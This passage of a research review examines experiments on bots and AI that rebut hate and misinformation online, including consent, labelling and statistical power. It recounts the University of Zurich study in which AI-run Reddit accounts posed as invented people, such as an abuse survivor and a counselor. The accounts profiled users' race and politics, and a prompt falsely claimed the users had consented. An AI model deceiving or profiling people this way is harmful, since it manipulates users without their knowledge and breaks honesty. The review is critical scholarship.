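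Length probably matters because it leaves room for that evidence. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote between about 820 and 2,580 words per conversation, while a tailored reply on X had 30 to 40 words. But no study has compared a full conversation with a single short message containing the best of the same evidence, so the effect of length alone is unknown.

The speaker's identity seems to matter less than Bär and colleagues supposed, at least in a conversation. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which the debunking still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. In the earlier studies, participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the results together suggest that people respond to good arguments from both humans and AIs. This may not hold when a machine appeals to empathy, because the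 speaker's sincerity is part of that message.

Privacy may also help, because people can concede a point to a chatbot without losing standing, whereas deleting a post after a public rebuke can look like surrender. This fits the finding that public corrections on Twitter made people's later retweets slightly worse. However, none of the conversation studies tested the idea by varying the audience.

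Consent affects who takes part and how they behave. People who agree to discuss a theory for several minutes are probably more open to argument than the average person who posts it online. Random assignment makes the comparison within a study fair without making the participants typical. In the 2026 experiments, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, and those who used it often were harder to persuade.

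Single replies and conversations are hard to compare, perhaps mainly because the studies measured different outcomes. The conversation studies had participants rate their belief on a slider. Moving it from 70 to 57 takes no effort, and none of these studies checked whether participants later posted fewer falsehoods. The experiments on X counted posts but did not measure belief. Either a single reply or a conversation might change some minds without changing behavior.

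A field test could settle much of this by offering some users a debunking conversation and then tracking what they post. No such test seems to have appeared as of late 2026. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) came closer to live events by recruiting people within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, but it was still a survey experiment. A covert experiment on Reddit showed real users AI-written arguments, but without the consent that participants in the conversation studies had given.

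Rabb and colleagues consider getting people to talk to the chatbot a central challenge. If few people accept an invitation, the average effect on everyone invited will be small. For example, if 1% of the users who see an invitation accept it (an invented figure) and their belief falls by 13 points, the average fall among everyone invited would be 0.13 points. Invitations might do better where people are already asking questions, such as by tagging Grok under a post, but most of those users are asking about something someone else wrote.

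## Hidden bots, labelled bots and consent

In most of the debunking studies, participants knew they were talking to an AI, but most of the accounts that rebuked or corrected strangers on Twitter looked like ordinary people. If these rebukes and corrections work only when people think a human sent them, they would not work for a platform or charity that labelled its bots.

Some interventions do seem to depend on disguise. Munger's most effective account appeared to belong to a white man with 500 followers, and a labelled bot can't pass as one. Revealing the bot afterwards would also weaken the message, because a man who learns that his critic wasn't real can no longer treat the reply as evidence of what other white men think. One reply that Gennaro and colleagues tested mentioned a hurt friend or colleague, which a bot doesn't have. Twitter's prompts and Facebook's warnings don't need disguise,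 because they come openly from the companies.

### Awards from a "human" and a bot

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) varied whether awards on Reddit appeared to come from an ordinary user or a bot. From April 2025 to January 2026, they picked 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest communities and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, the user received an award worth $1 with a one-line message. The sender either looked like an ordinary user or introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the contribution had won a lottery. Users in the ninth condition received nothing. Software sent all the awards, including those that appeared to come from ordinary users.

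Awards did not make people write more over the next 12 hours, whether they seemed to come from a human or a bot. People were more likely to reply by private message to the bot disguised as a human than to the undisguised bot. They replied to the disguised bot less often when it mentioned a lottery than when it praised their logic or morals.

The bot's lottery award seemed to backfire. People who won it made fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009). But Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple tests and decided against it after seeing the results. Neither result would be significant after correcting for even just the eight comparisons with the control group, because the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006. They also report no significant difference between the bot's lottery award and the "human" lottery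 award, which is the comparison needed to attribute the backfire to the bot label.

Oda and colleagues call transparent labels essential. The label made little difference to what people did next, so the case for labels has to rest mainly on honesty. But an award is a compliment, and people may be less comfortable with criticism from a bot.

### The same arguments under two labels

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of labelling a chatbot as an AI in debunking conversations. The researchers recruited 554 British and American adults who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. One group debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. Another group debated it with the same model but believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.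 To keep up the pretense, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours.

Compared with an unrelated chat, the debate lowered belief by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 points under the human label. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom. The team had expected the AI label to lower belief more, reasoning that people lose less face by conceding to a machine.

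The gap is probably smaller than the reported 5.9 points. The team dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and kept the 182 who believed it, and people who believe a deception may be easier to persuade in general. If the doubters had reacted like those who knew they were talking to an AI, the average gap across everyone told that their partner was human would be about 4 points (5.9 × 182 / 269). The model also wrote in a blunter, more human style in both groups, which may have seemed odd coming from a declared AI.

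The earlier experiment in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no meaningful difference between the two labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is involved, or have become warier since the earlier data were collected, but they cannot tell from their experiment which explanation is correct. In both experiments, the AI still changed minds when people knew they were talking to an AI, so this method does not require hiding that it is an AI, even if doing so sometimes helps.

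People may also react to what they believe about a particular AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people led to believe a chatbot was politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive (by 0.31 SD) and less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. This fits the partisan split over fact-checks labelled as coming from Grok.

There is much less evidence about labelled bots that approach strangers. Podolak and colleagues had some promising results with a labelled bot on Polish Twitter, but they did not send the same replies from an unlabelled account. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account, identified as an AI agent, that challenged claims made in videos. YouTube removed many of its first comments, possibly because they contained links or were identified as coming from a bot. Comments without links,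 posted hours apart, mostly stayed up. Some drew likes and real discussion, while one user answered "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The test had no control group, so these reactions are anecdotal.

### The University of Zurich experiment

The most notorious hidden bots argued with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users where members post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. If a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to these posts without telling anyone. The university has not named the researchers, and their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), is anonymous.

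The system first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models were given only the post. For personalized replies, another model processed the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, the team trained GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas, to match the community's style. In every case the system drafted 16 replies and ran a knockout tournament in which a language model picked the winner. The system posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

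| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Other users' replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, raised the rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which is far too little to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

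The comparison with human users is weaker evidence than the comparison among the three kinds of AI reply, because human replies were not randomly assigned. The human figure includes anyone who chose to comment, regardless of effort, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The team reports that the AI replies' advantage held after accounting for how quickly replies appeared, and that personalized replies did better than 98% of the community's most experienced persuaders.

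Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticizes the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or deleted posts. Deletion is a concern because the team replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that were not deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI replies earned roughly 70 deltas. That is 6.6% of all 1,061 posts, still more than twice the human rate. The AI was probably persuasive by the community's own measure, although a delta does not show that the poster's change of view lasted.

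The experiment cannot show whether the bots' results depended on deception, because the team never labelled any bot as AI and did not randomize which bots claimed a false identity.

#### Invented lives

The community's moderators listed some of the identities in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). One account claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. Others posed as a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

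Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal, professional or demographic identity. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which readers have no way to check, and only 4% cited formal credentials, which readers can sometimes verify.

Jaidka and Ahmed also describe the bots as unusually combative, because 93% of the bots' comments disagreed with the poster or corrected them. But the community's rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it, so the figure is weak evidence of that.

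According to NBC 6's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*, the researchers said that they had told the models to avoid "deception and lying about true events" and that one of them had read every comment before it was posted. They found nothing harmful or deceptive in the comments the moderators had flagged, "other than the potential ethical issue of impersonation itself". That exception is a large one, because a person had read and approved an account of a rape that never happened.

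The instructions for profiling users also said that the users had given informed consent, when none of them had. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt, which added that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

The draft reports that users never suspected that AI had written the comments, and suggests that networks of such bots could therefore blend into online communities. But these accounts did not blend in completely. Only 13 of the more than 30 were still active when the moderators published their list, and the moderators said Reddit had already removed the others. Reddit may have caught them for spam-like behavior rather than for using AI.

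#### How everyone responded

The team wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment ended. It apologized for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, asked for a public apology and asked the university to prevent publication.

The university's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. It said that it had no power to block publication, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value. On April 26, the moderators told the community about the experiment. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced that Reddit had banned the accounts and said the company was preparing legal demands.

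The university then told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. That advice was not binding. The moderators say the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the team switched to personalized ones without returning to the committee. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities first.

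The researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologized, said they regretted the discomfort they had caused, and permanently stopped using the data.

### Consent and debriefing in other studies

The Zurich team went further than others in this field, but it was not unusual in experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part.

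| Study | What people saw | Consent beforehand | What people learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munger, racist slurs | Invented men | None | Nothing |
| Bär and colleagues | Replies written by people or AI | None | Debriefing, with the option to withdraw |
| Zurich team | AI accounts posing as people | None | Notice to moderators, who told the community |
| Oda and colleagues | A declared bot or a supposed human | None | A public post planned for when the study is published |
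| Ballot and colleagues | A declared AI or a supposed human | Yes, including to deceptive studies in general | Debriefing, with the option to withdraw |

Hemphill and colleagues also made their automated Reddit accounts look human by giving them human-like posting histories. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar, though many of those studies only read posts.

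Researchers usually defend covert experiments in two ways. The first is that anyone who posts in public accepts the risk that a stranger will answer. This is a reasonable defense of sending one polite sentence to someone who has just used a slur, because anybody could have sent it. The defense is weaker on r/ChangeMyView, where users ask for counterarguments but the community bans undisclosed AI, so they had good reason to expect replies from people. Users who post an opinion also have not agreed to let software search their history for clues to their race and politics.

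The second defense is that telling people would spoil the test. The Zurich team said disclosure would have made its study unfeasible. This is partly true, because people who know a reply is part of an experiment may behave better or argue harder. The moderators point out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the community's discussions, but that method cannot show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

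Researchers who need surprise can still get some forms of permission. Ballot and colleagues recruited people who had agreed in advance to take part in deceptive studies, but did not tell them what the deception would be. Researchers can also ask a community's representatives. A moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the group was happy to help researchers who approached it first. The moderators say they would have refused this study, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

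Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose running experiments on Bluesky, an open platform where outsiders can build their own feeds and apps. Researchers could recruit people who choose to use an experimental feed, but this would not help them test replies to people who never volunteered.

Debriefing is harder on a large platform than in a laboratory. Oda and colleagues planned a public post listing the team's accounts, and rejected private messages because users would probably not remember a minor award. Most recipients will never see the post. Bär and colleagues show that a team can debrief the people it contacted. People are also more likely to remember a public rebuke than a badge. A drawback of debriefing is that it tells people they may have met other bots without knowing.

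Some objections concern harm that debriefing individuals could not repair. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they did not. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, who ran the separate r/science experiment, wrote that "this experiment was unethical". The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told The Washington Post (2025) that high social value can justify deception, but that researchers should also involve the communities they study when planning the work.

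### What the rules now require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure in many of these cases since August 2, 2026. Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A team that builds a reply bot on another company's model would probably count as a provider. The Act can also apply to organizations outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

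The disclosure rule clearly covers a bot that posts by itself, but it may not cover a person who pastes AI-written replies into an ordinary account, as in the experiment by Bär and colleagues. A separate duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so the disclosure rule might not apply to a study like the Zurich one, though it would apply to a company running the same bots.

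Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A bot that poses as a person to discourage slurs would probably not meet the harm condition, so Article 50 is more relevant.

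Platform and company rules can be stricter than the law, with no exemption for research. Reddit forbids misleading impersonation and requires users to follow each community's rules, and r/ChangeMyView's rules ban undisclosed AI. A widely used code of manners for Reddit bots also recommends putting "bot" in the account's name, although this is only a custom. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, OpenAI's January 2025 usage policy requires disclosure when people are interacting with an automated system. The Zurich team's experiment, which used an OpenAI model, was still running at that time.

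These rules only help if someone enforces them. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit said it was doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). This had some effect on Oda and colleagues' experiment. About six months in, Reddit hid the activity of two of their "human" accounts from other users, but the rest continued without disruption.

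Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure is not enough, and that independent auditors should also examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. Readers know that an AI has no past, so a label would have shown them that the survivor and the counselor were invented. They still would not have known from the label whether the evidence in the same comment was accurate or fairly chosen.

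## How large, lasting and reliable the effects are

Most of the messages tested on real users changed behavior only slightly, whether or not the sender was a declared bot, and most studies followed people for a month or less. The table gives one main result from each major study. Where a study compared several messages, the row usually shows the most successful one. This makes the messages look more effective than they are, because the best of several results is partly luck. A dash in the last column means the study reported no sign of backfire.

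| Study and intervention | Sample | Outcome | Absolute effect | Relative or SD effect | Longest follow-up | Sign of backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger, rebuke from a white account with 500 followers | 242 men | Slurs per day, first week | −0.26 | Not reported | 2 months | More slurs from identifiable men after one type of rebuke |
| Siegel and Badaan, endorsed religious appeal | 957 users | Anti-Shia tweets, days 15–30 | −6.4 | −75% | 30 days | More slurs after a plain rebuke where friends posted them |
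| Hangartner and colleagues, empathy reply | 1,350 users | Deleted the tweet | +8.4 points | +0.21 SD | 4 weeks | – |
| Gennaro and colleagues, perspective reply | 2,102 users | Deleted the tweet | +3.6 points | +0.14 SD | 4 weeks | Angry replies |
| Bär and colleagues, standard warning | 2,664 users | Hateful posts | −1.03 | −11% | 2 weeks | Fewer deletions after empathy replies |
| Yildirim and colleagues, suspension warning | 4,327 users | Hateful share of tweets, first week | −0.7 points | −10% | 1 month | – |
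| Bilewicz and colleagues, Reddit bot | 891 users | Share of comments attacking someone | −0.6 to −0.8 points | About −25% to −35% | 60 days | – |
| Hemphill and colleagues, Reddit bot | 23,756 users | Posted another insult | About 0 | Odds +1.3% | 1 week | More insults predicted from people with few earlier ones |
| Mosleh and colleagues, public correction | 2,000 users | Quality of retweeted news | Not reported | −1% to −1.4% | 24 hours | Worse on average |
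| Chuai and colleagues (2026), Community Note | 19,854 accounts | Original posts | About 0 | −0.1% | 4 weeks | 10.2% more posts from the most misleading quarter |
| Pennycook and colleagues, private accuracy question | 5,379 users | Quality of news shared, from 0 to 1 | +0.016 | +4.8% | 24 hours | – |
| Lin and Pennycook, Facebook accuracy ads | 33 million users | Shared misinformation within an hour | −0.004 points | −1.8% | 3 weeks | – |
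| Jahani and colleagues, celebrity videos | 73,136 users | Hate posts over 20 weeks | About −0.1 a month | −2.5% | 4 months after the ads | – |
| Katsaros and colleagues, prompt before a reply | 219,052 users | Offensive replies | −0.40 | −6.4% | 6 weeks | – |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, deletion with a warning | 412 million comments | Violations, first week | −0.12 | About −50% | 28 days | – |
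| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversation with an AI | 2,044 people | Belief, from 0 to 100 | −12 to −17 (before data corrections) | About −20% | 2 months | – |

### What can and cannot share a scale

These rows can't be meaningfully ranked from best to worst because they measure different outcomes. Deleting a tweet is a single act, a count of hateful posts depends on the classifier, and a participant gives up nothing by moving a belief slider. The percentages also have different baselines. The 50% fall on Facebook applies to people who had just written a borderline violent comment, while the 1.8% fall applies to all users shown an ad, nearly all of whom would have shared no misinformation in that hour anyway. The amount of treatment also varies, from one short reply to an ad that the people it reached saw 52 times on average.

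Converting effects to standard deviations does not make them comparable across studies. A few users write most of the hateful posts, so including or losing a handful of them changes the standard deviation, and therefore the effect size, even if the message works equally well.

One outcome that can be compared fairly is whether people deleted a hateful post after a reply that appealed to empathy. Three experiments measured this. The deletion rate rose by 8.4 percentage points in the first and 3.6 in the second, but fell by about 2.8 in the third (Bär and colleagues). Weighting each result by its precision gives an average rise of about 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to +2.5). However, if empathy replies had the same effect everywhere, differences this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the average describes none of the three experiments well. Something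 about the users, the wording or the platform changed the effect enough to reverse it.

### How long the effects last

Eleven of the 16 studies in the table followed people for between a day and a month. Most of the experiments with replies sent each person a single message, so they measure how long the effect of one message lasts, which is not what a platform running a permanent program would most want to know.

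Several studies found an early effect but could no longer detect it later, including Munger at two months and Yildirim and colleagues at one month. The effect may have faded, or there may have been too little data to detect it. Suppose a reply prevents one slur per user in the first week and none afterwards. If the first week's estimate has a standard error of 0.4, the effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant. Over four weeks the total is still one slur per user, but if each week's random variation is independent, the standard error doubles to 0.8 and the effect is no longer significant.

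But an effect that never faded can produce much the same results. If the reply prevented a quarter of a slur every week, but chance made the first week's estimate four times too high, the four-week estimate would average 1.75 slurs prevented. Random variation in the other three weeks would still make that estimate statistically non-significant about 40% of the time. Significant estimates from small studies can easily be four times too high, as the calculation below shows.

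To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the early and late effects directly, which takes far more people. If an effect falls from 0.1 SD in the first week to 0.05 SD in the fourth, an experiment needs about 12,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Only studies as large as those of the Nigerian campaign, the Twitter prompts and the Facebook ads come near that. Siegel and Badaan did report separate periods, and the effect they found showed no sign of fading within the month.

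The Nigerian campaign has the longest follow-up of behavior. Jahani and colleagues estimate that 88% of the drop in total posting persisted, using the same indirect method that gave the 75% figure for hate. The lasting change may therefore mostly have been that people used X less.

There is little evidence that repeating a message makes its effect last. Chuai and colleagues found no significant change in posting after an account's second to fifth Community Note, or after its sixth and later ones. Accounts with notes on more than one post made up only 36% of corrected accounts but received 76% of the corrections. On Twitter, people cancelled fewer replies with each new prompt. The accuracy ads didn't run long enough to show whether their effect would wear off.

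Debunking conversations held up better, at least in participants' own ratings of their belief two months later.

### Angry replies, worse subgroups and worse averages

Writers on this subject use "backfire" for three different things: an angry reply, worse behavior in a subgroup, and worse behavior on average.

Munger found that angry replies to the messages were common, and so did Gennaro and colleagues. But the control group had no message to answer, so these replies are not evidence that the messages made anyone behave worse. In both experiments, the most successful messages improved behavior despite the anger. Whoever runs the account still has to deal with the abuse. On Polish Twitter, the bot's replies were also followed by longer arguments under the hateful tweets.

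It is harder to establish that a reply made a subgroup behave worse. Munger found worse behavior among identifiable men rebuked by a black account with few followers, and Siegel and Badaan found it among users whose friends often posted slurs. Bär and colleagues compared subscribers to X Premium, whose posts X promotes, with other users. The tailored empathy reply had a worse effect on subscribers' later hateful posts (p = 0.012), and both kinds of empathy reply had a worse effect on their toxicity (p = 0.049 and 0.024). A worse effect than on other users does not by itself show that subscribers would have behaved better if left alone. The study's four replies and three outcomes gave 12 such comparisons, and none of the three results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that number.

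The best-supported case is the rise in posting after a first Community Note among the most misleading quarter of authors. A second statistical method also showed an increase, of 2.5 posts a week (p = 0.013). Using a different measure, Chuai and colleagues found a similar pattern among authors who, in the previous four weeks, had at least two posts with proposed notes that hadn't yet gained enough ratings to appear. These authors posted 9.0% more after their first displayed note. Popular or very active accounts may also attract such proposed notes, so the measure doesn't isolate dishonesty.

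Evidence that a message made people behave worse on average is rarer. Mosleh and colleagues found that people retweeted slightly lower-quality content after being publicly corrected. Bär and colleagues found that people deleted fewer posts after receiving tailored empathetic replies, though this result would not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ferrali and Larreguy found that replies harmed the people they defended, whose followers engaged with them less on average.

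### What small experiments can detect

An experiment's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when the effect is real. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations (SD), which is 0.2 SD for 50 people per group. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.39 SD with groups of that size.

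If the true effect is 0.1 SD, an estimate will be above +0.39 SD about 7.2% of the time and below −0.39 SD about 0.7% of the time, so power is about 8%. The significant estimates will average 0.48 SD in size, nearly five times the true effect. About one in 11 of them will point in the wrong direction, so a helpful message can appear to backfire in a small study.

For 80% power, the required number in each group is

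2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The next table applies this to four of the counterspeech experiments. Where the groups differ in size, the standard error is √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

| Comparison with the control group | People in the two groups | Smallest significant estimate | Power if the true effect is 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munger, one type of account | About 50 and 51 | 0.39 SD | 8% |
| Hangartner and colleagues, empathy | 259 and 538 | 0.15 SD | 26% |
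| Bär and colleagues, one type of reply | About 530 and 530 | 0.12 SD | 37% |
| Gennaro and colleagues, all perspective replies | 1,093 and 632 | 0.10 SD | 52% |
| Size needed for 80% power | 1,570 and 1,570 | 0.07 SD | 80% |

The true effects may be larger than 0.1 SD. Researchers can also gain statistical power by adjusting for how each person behaved beforehand, as Munger did. If people's earlier and later use of slurs has a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment roughly halves the number of people needed. It helps much less with deletions, because a user's earlier posts poorly predict whether they will delete a particular tweet.

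Low statistical power misleads readers more when null results stay unpublished. Suppose 100 teams each ran an experiment with 50 people per group on a message with a true effect of 0.1 SD. About eight would get a significant result, and if journals published only those, readers would conclude that the message had a large effect. Some null results have been published, including those on Nextdoor, on harassment of activists and on Community Notes. The bigger gap is in platforms' own experiments, which companies usually do not disclose and outsiders cannot reproduce, according to Condom-Tibau and colleagues.

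### Missing users, misread posts and other sources of error

People who post hate often lose their accounts. In the four weeks after Gennaro and colleagues sent their replies, Twitter suspended 253 users, 61 deleted their accounts, 12 made them private, and the team could not retrieve data for 13 more. The team excluded all 339, or 14% of the sample. This is safe only if the replies did not affect who disappeared. If a rebuke provoked some users into angry posts that got them suspended, the reply groups would lose their angriest users while the control group kept them, making the rebuke look more effective than it was.

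Most groups lost similar shares of users, but the perspective-getting group's loss was about 4 percentage points lower than the control group's (p = 0.029). If all the missing users had kept their tweet up, the rise in deletions would be about 3.0 points instead of 3.6. The team's own checks, which included the missing users, gave similar results.

Munger counted missing accounts as posting no slurs. Jahani and colleagues dropped 4,649 users who left, went private or were suspended during the follow-up, and found no significant difference in losses between the groups.

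Classifier mistakes tend to make real effects look smaller. For example, suppose a user writes 1,000 posts, 10 of them hateful, and a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It counts about 28 posts as hateful, including 20 that aren't. If a reply then halves the user's hateful posts to five, the count falls only to 24, so the measured reduction is 14% instead of 50%.

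Wrongly flagging posts as hateful can also create apparent effects. If a user posts half as much about everything, the number of wrongly flagged posts halves too, so part of the apparent fall in hate is only a fall in posting. This matters for the Nigerian campaign, where total posts fell. Mistakes can also affect who is included in a study. When Jahani and colleagues checked 50 of the users their software had selected, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate.

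Studies that test many messages and outcomes are more likely to find an effect by chance. In the study by Gennaro and colleagues, the analogical reply was the most successful of the three perspective replies at increasing deletions, but correcting for this problem raised its p-value from 0.013 to 0.052. The p-value for perspective-getting rose from 0.050 to 0.200. Only the result for the three replies combined clearly survived correction (p = 0.012).

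Spillover between users can also bias the results. If someone in the control group sees a friend rebuked and posts fewer slurs as a result, the two groups become more alike and the study underestimates the effect. If rebuked users draw their friends into a fight, the study misses that harm. Munger had planned to test for effects on the men's networks but found it technically unworkable.

Jahani and colleagues designed their experiment to measure spillover but detected none among participants. About 78% of the accounts that participants reposted changed from one month to the next, so few relationships lasted long enough to carry much influence. On a platform like this, spillover may be less of a problem than in a school or a village. The result is less informative about public replies, which strangers can read in the same thread.

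### What systematic reviews have found

*Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate* (Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, found two eligible studies among 41,177 references. A systematic review looks for every study that meets rules set in advance, which guards against picking only the encouraging ones. Of the 748 documents the reviewers read in full, 411 evaluated no suitable intervention, and about 290 tested how accurately software detects hate speech rather than whether anything reduces it. Six more studies lacked figures that the calculation required, such as standard errors.

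Together, the two studies gave an effect of −0.134 SD, meaning slightly less hateful content, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.321 to +0.054 (p = 0.161). The abstract misprints the upper limit as −0.054, which would make the result statistically significant. Windisch and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to say whether such interventions work.

Even that cautious summary makes the evidence sound more relevant than it is, because neither study counted hateful posts on a real platform. One, by Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter, measured how hostile comments were in an artificial forum in Germany. The other, by Bodine-Baron and colleagues, asked Indonesians who had seen a campaign for tolerance how they would respond to a dispute. Windisch and colleagues counted the answer "use social media" as antisocial, although someone could use social media without posting hate. Bodine-Baron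 and colleagues collected results at 5, 10 and 15 weeks but reported only the last.

The German study also tested removing hostile comments. Hostility was 0.33 SD lower when participants saw only friendly and neutral comments than when they saw an ordinary mix, and 0.11 SD lower when they saw replies objecting to hostile comments. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so this only weakly suggests that removal does more than counterspeech.

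The review covered studies published through 2020, so it did not include the experiments by Hangartner and by Bilewicz or nearly any of the work on language models. Later reviews have not settled the question. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) suggests that no single strategy may suit every case and calls for more testing on real platforms, and Schirch and colleagues found mixed evidence for many kinds of reply. A new meta-analysis could include many more experiments, but if their results differ as sharply as those of the three experiments on empathy, explaining why would be more useful than averaging them.

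### Changes at Twitter since 2022

Most of the evidence on public replies comes from Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Bär and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024, on a platform they describe as more hostile. They also cite research finding that X is less likely to remove hateful posts by Premium subscribers. A warning that once implied a threat of enforcement may no longer be credible.

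In the winter of 2021–22, about 11% of the users in Gennaro and colleagues' experiment were suspended or went private over four weeks, or 2.7% a week. In Bär and colleagues' 2024 experiment, 3.6% were suspended or went private over two weeks, or 1.8% a week. The lower rate is only weak evidence that enforcement declined, because the two teams chose their users differently.

Checking old results has also become harder. Jahani and colleagues found their participants by collecting 1.7 billion posts from 2.8 million Nigerian users through Twitter's data service in 2021 and 2022. Condom-Tibau and colleagues write that the main platforms have since increasingly restricted access to their data. They add that independent researchers cannot change how a closed platform works, cannot see what its users saw, and do not know how its systems produced the outcome. If a team repeated the empathy experiment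 on X today and did not find the same effect, the team could not tell whether the original finding was a fluke or X had changed.

It is also uncertain whether these effects hold on other platforms. Meta has introduced notes similar to X's on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube and TikTok are testing their own, but the main estimates of the effects of notes come from X. Sending the same replies on two platforms in the same month would show how much the effects of replies depend on the platform. Bluesky is the most practical place to start because it is open, but its users chose to be there, so a message that works on them might still fail on X.

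## What the record implies for AI systems that persuade for good

A beneficent persuader is an AI system used to change people's beliefs or behavior, for their own good or for others'. No published trial has tested one that ran permanently across a whole platform and replied to everyone who posted abuse or falsehoods. Any case for building such a system must therefore be inferred from shorter and mostly smaller tests.

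### The case for deployment

Abusive and false posts far outnumber the people available to answer them. Even r/science, which had 1,200 volunteer moderators in 2016, had about 11,000 subscribers per moderator. The median Community Note on X appeared about 18 hours after the post, when most of the reposting was over. Software can reply within a minute, and Podolak and colleagues paid about five cents per reply. Gennaro and colleagues got one extra deletion for about every 28 users contacted. If five-cent replies worked as well, each extra deletion would cost about $1.40.

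A reply leaves the post up, so a mistaken reply does less damage than a mistaken removal. A language model can also answer the particular reasons someone gives for a belief, which few moderators have time to do. The case for such interventions holds even if their effects are small. Twitter's prompt delayed users only a moment, so even a modest fall in offensive replies is worthwhile if it lasts.

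### From the trials to a permanent system

Most of the reply experiments sent each person one message, but a deployed bot would reply to the same people repeatedly. Suppose the first reply raises the chance of deletion by 3.6 percentage points and each later reply has half the effect of the one before (an invented rate). Replying once to each of ten hateful posts would then produce about 0.07 extra deletions per person, compared with 0.36 if the effect never faded. Some fading seems likely, since Twitter users cancelled fewer replies with each new prompt. Annoyance might also build up. Even dozens of showings of the Nigerian celebrity videos had only a small effect.

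Going from a few accounts to millions could make the replies less persuasive. If replies work by showing an offender what his own group accepts, they depend on the fact that a member of the group seems to have bothered to object. Once everyone knows that a company's software writes most of the objections, an objection shows only how the company set up its software. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), which describes an AI built to win policy debates, warns that similar software could flood forums with well-sourced rebuttals, creating a false consensus or crowding out real discussion.

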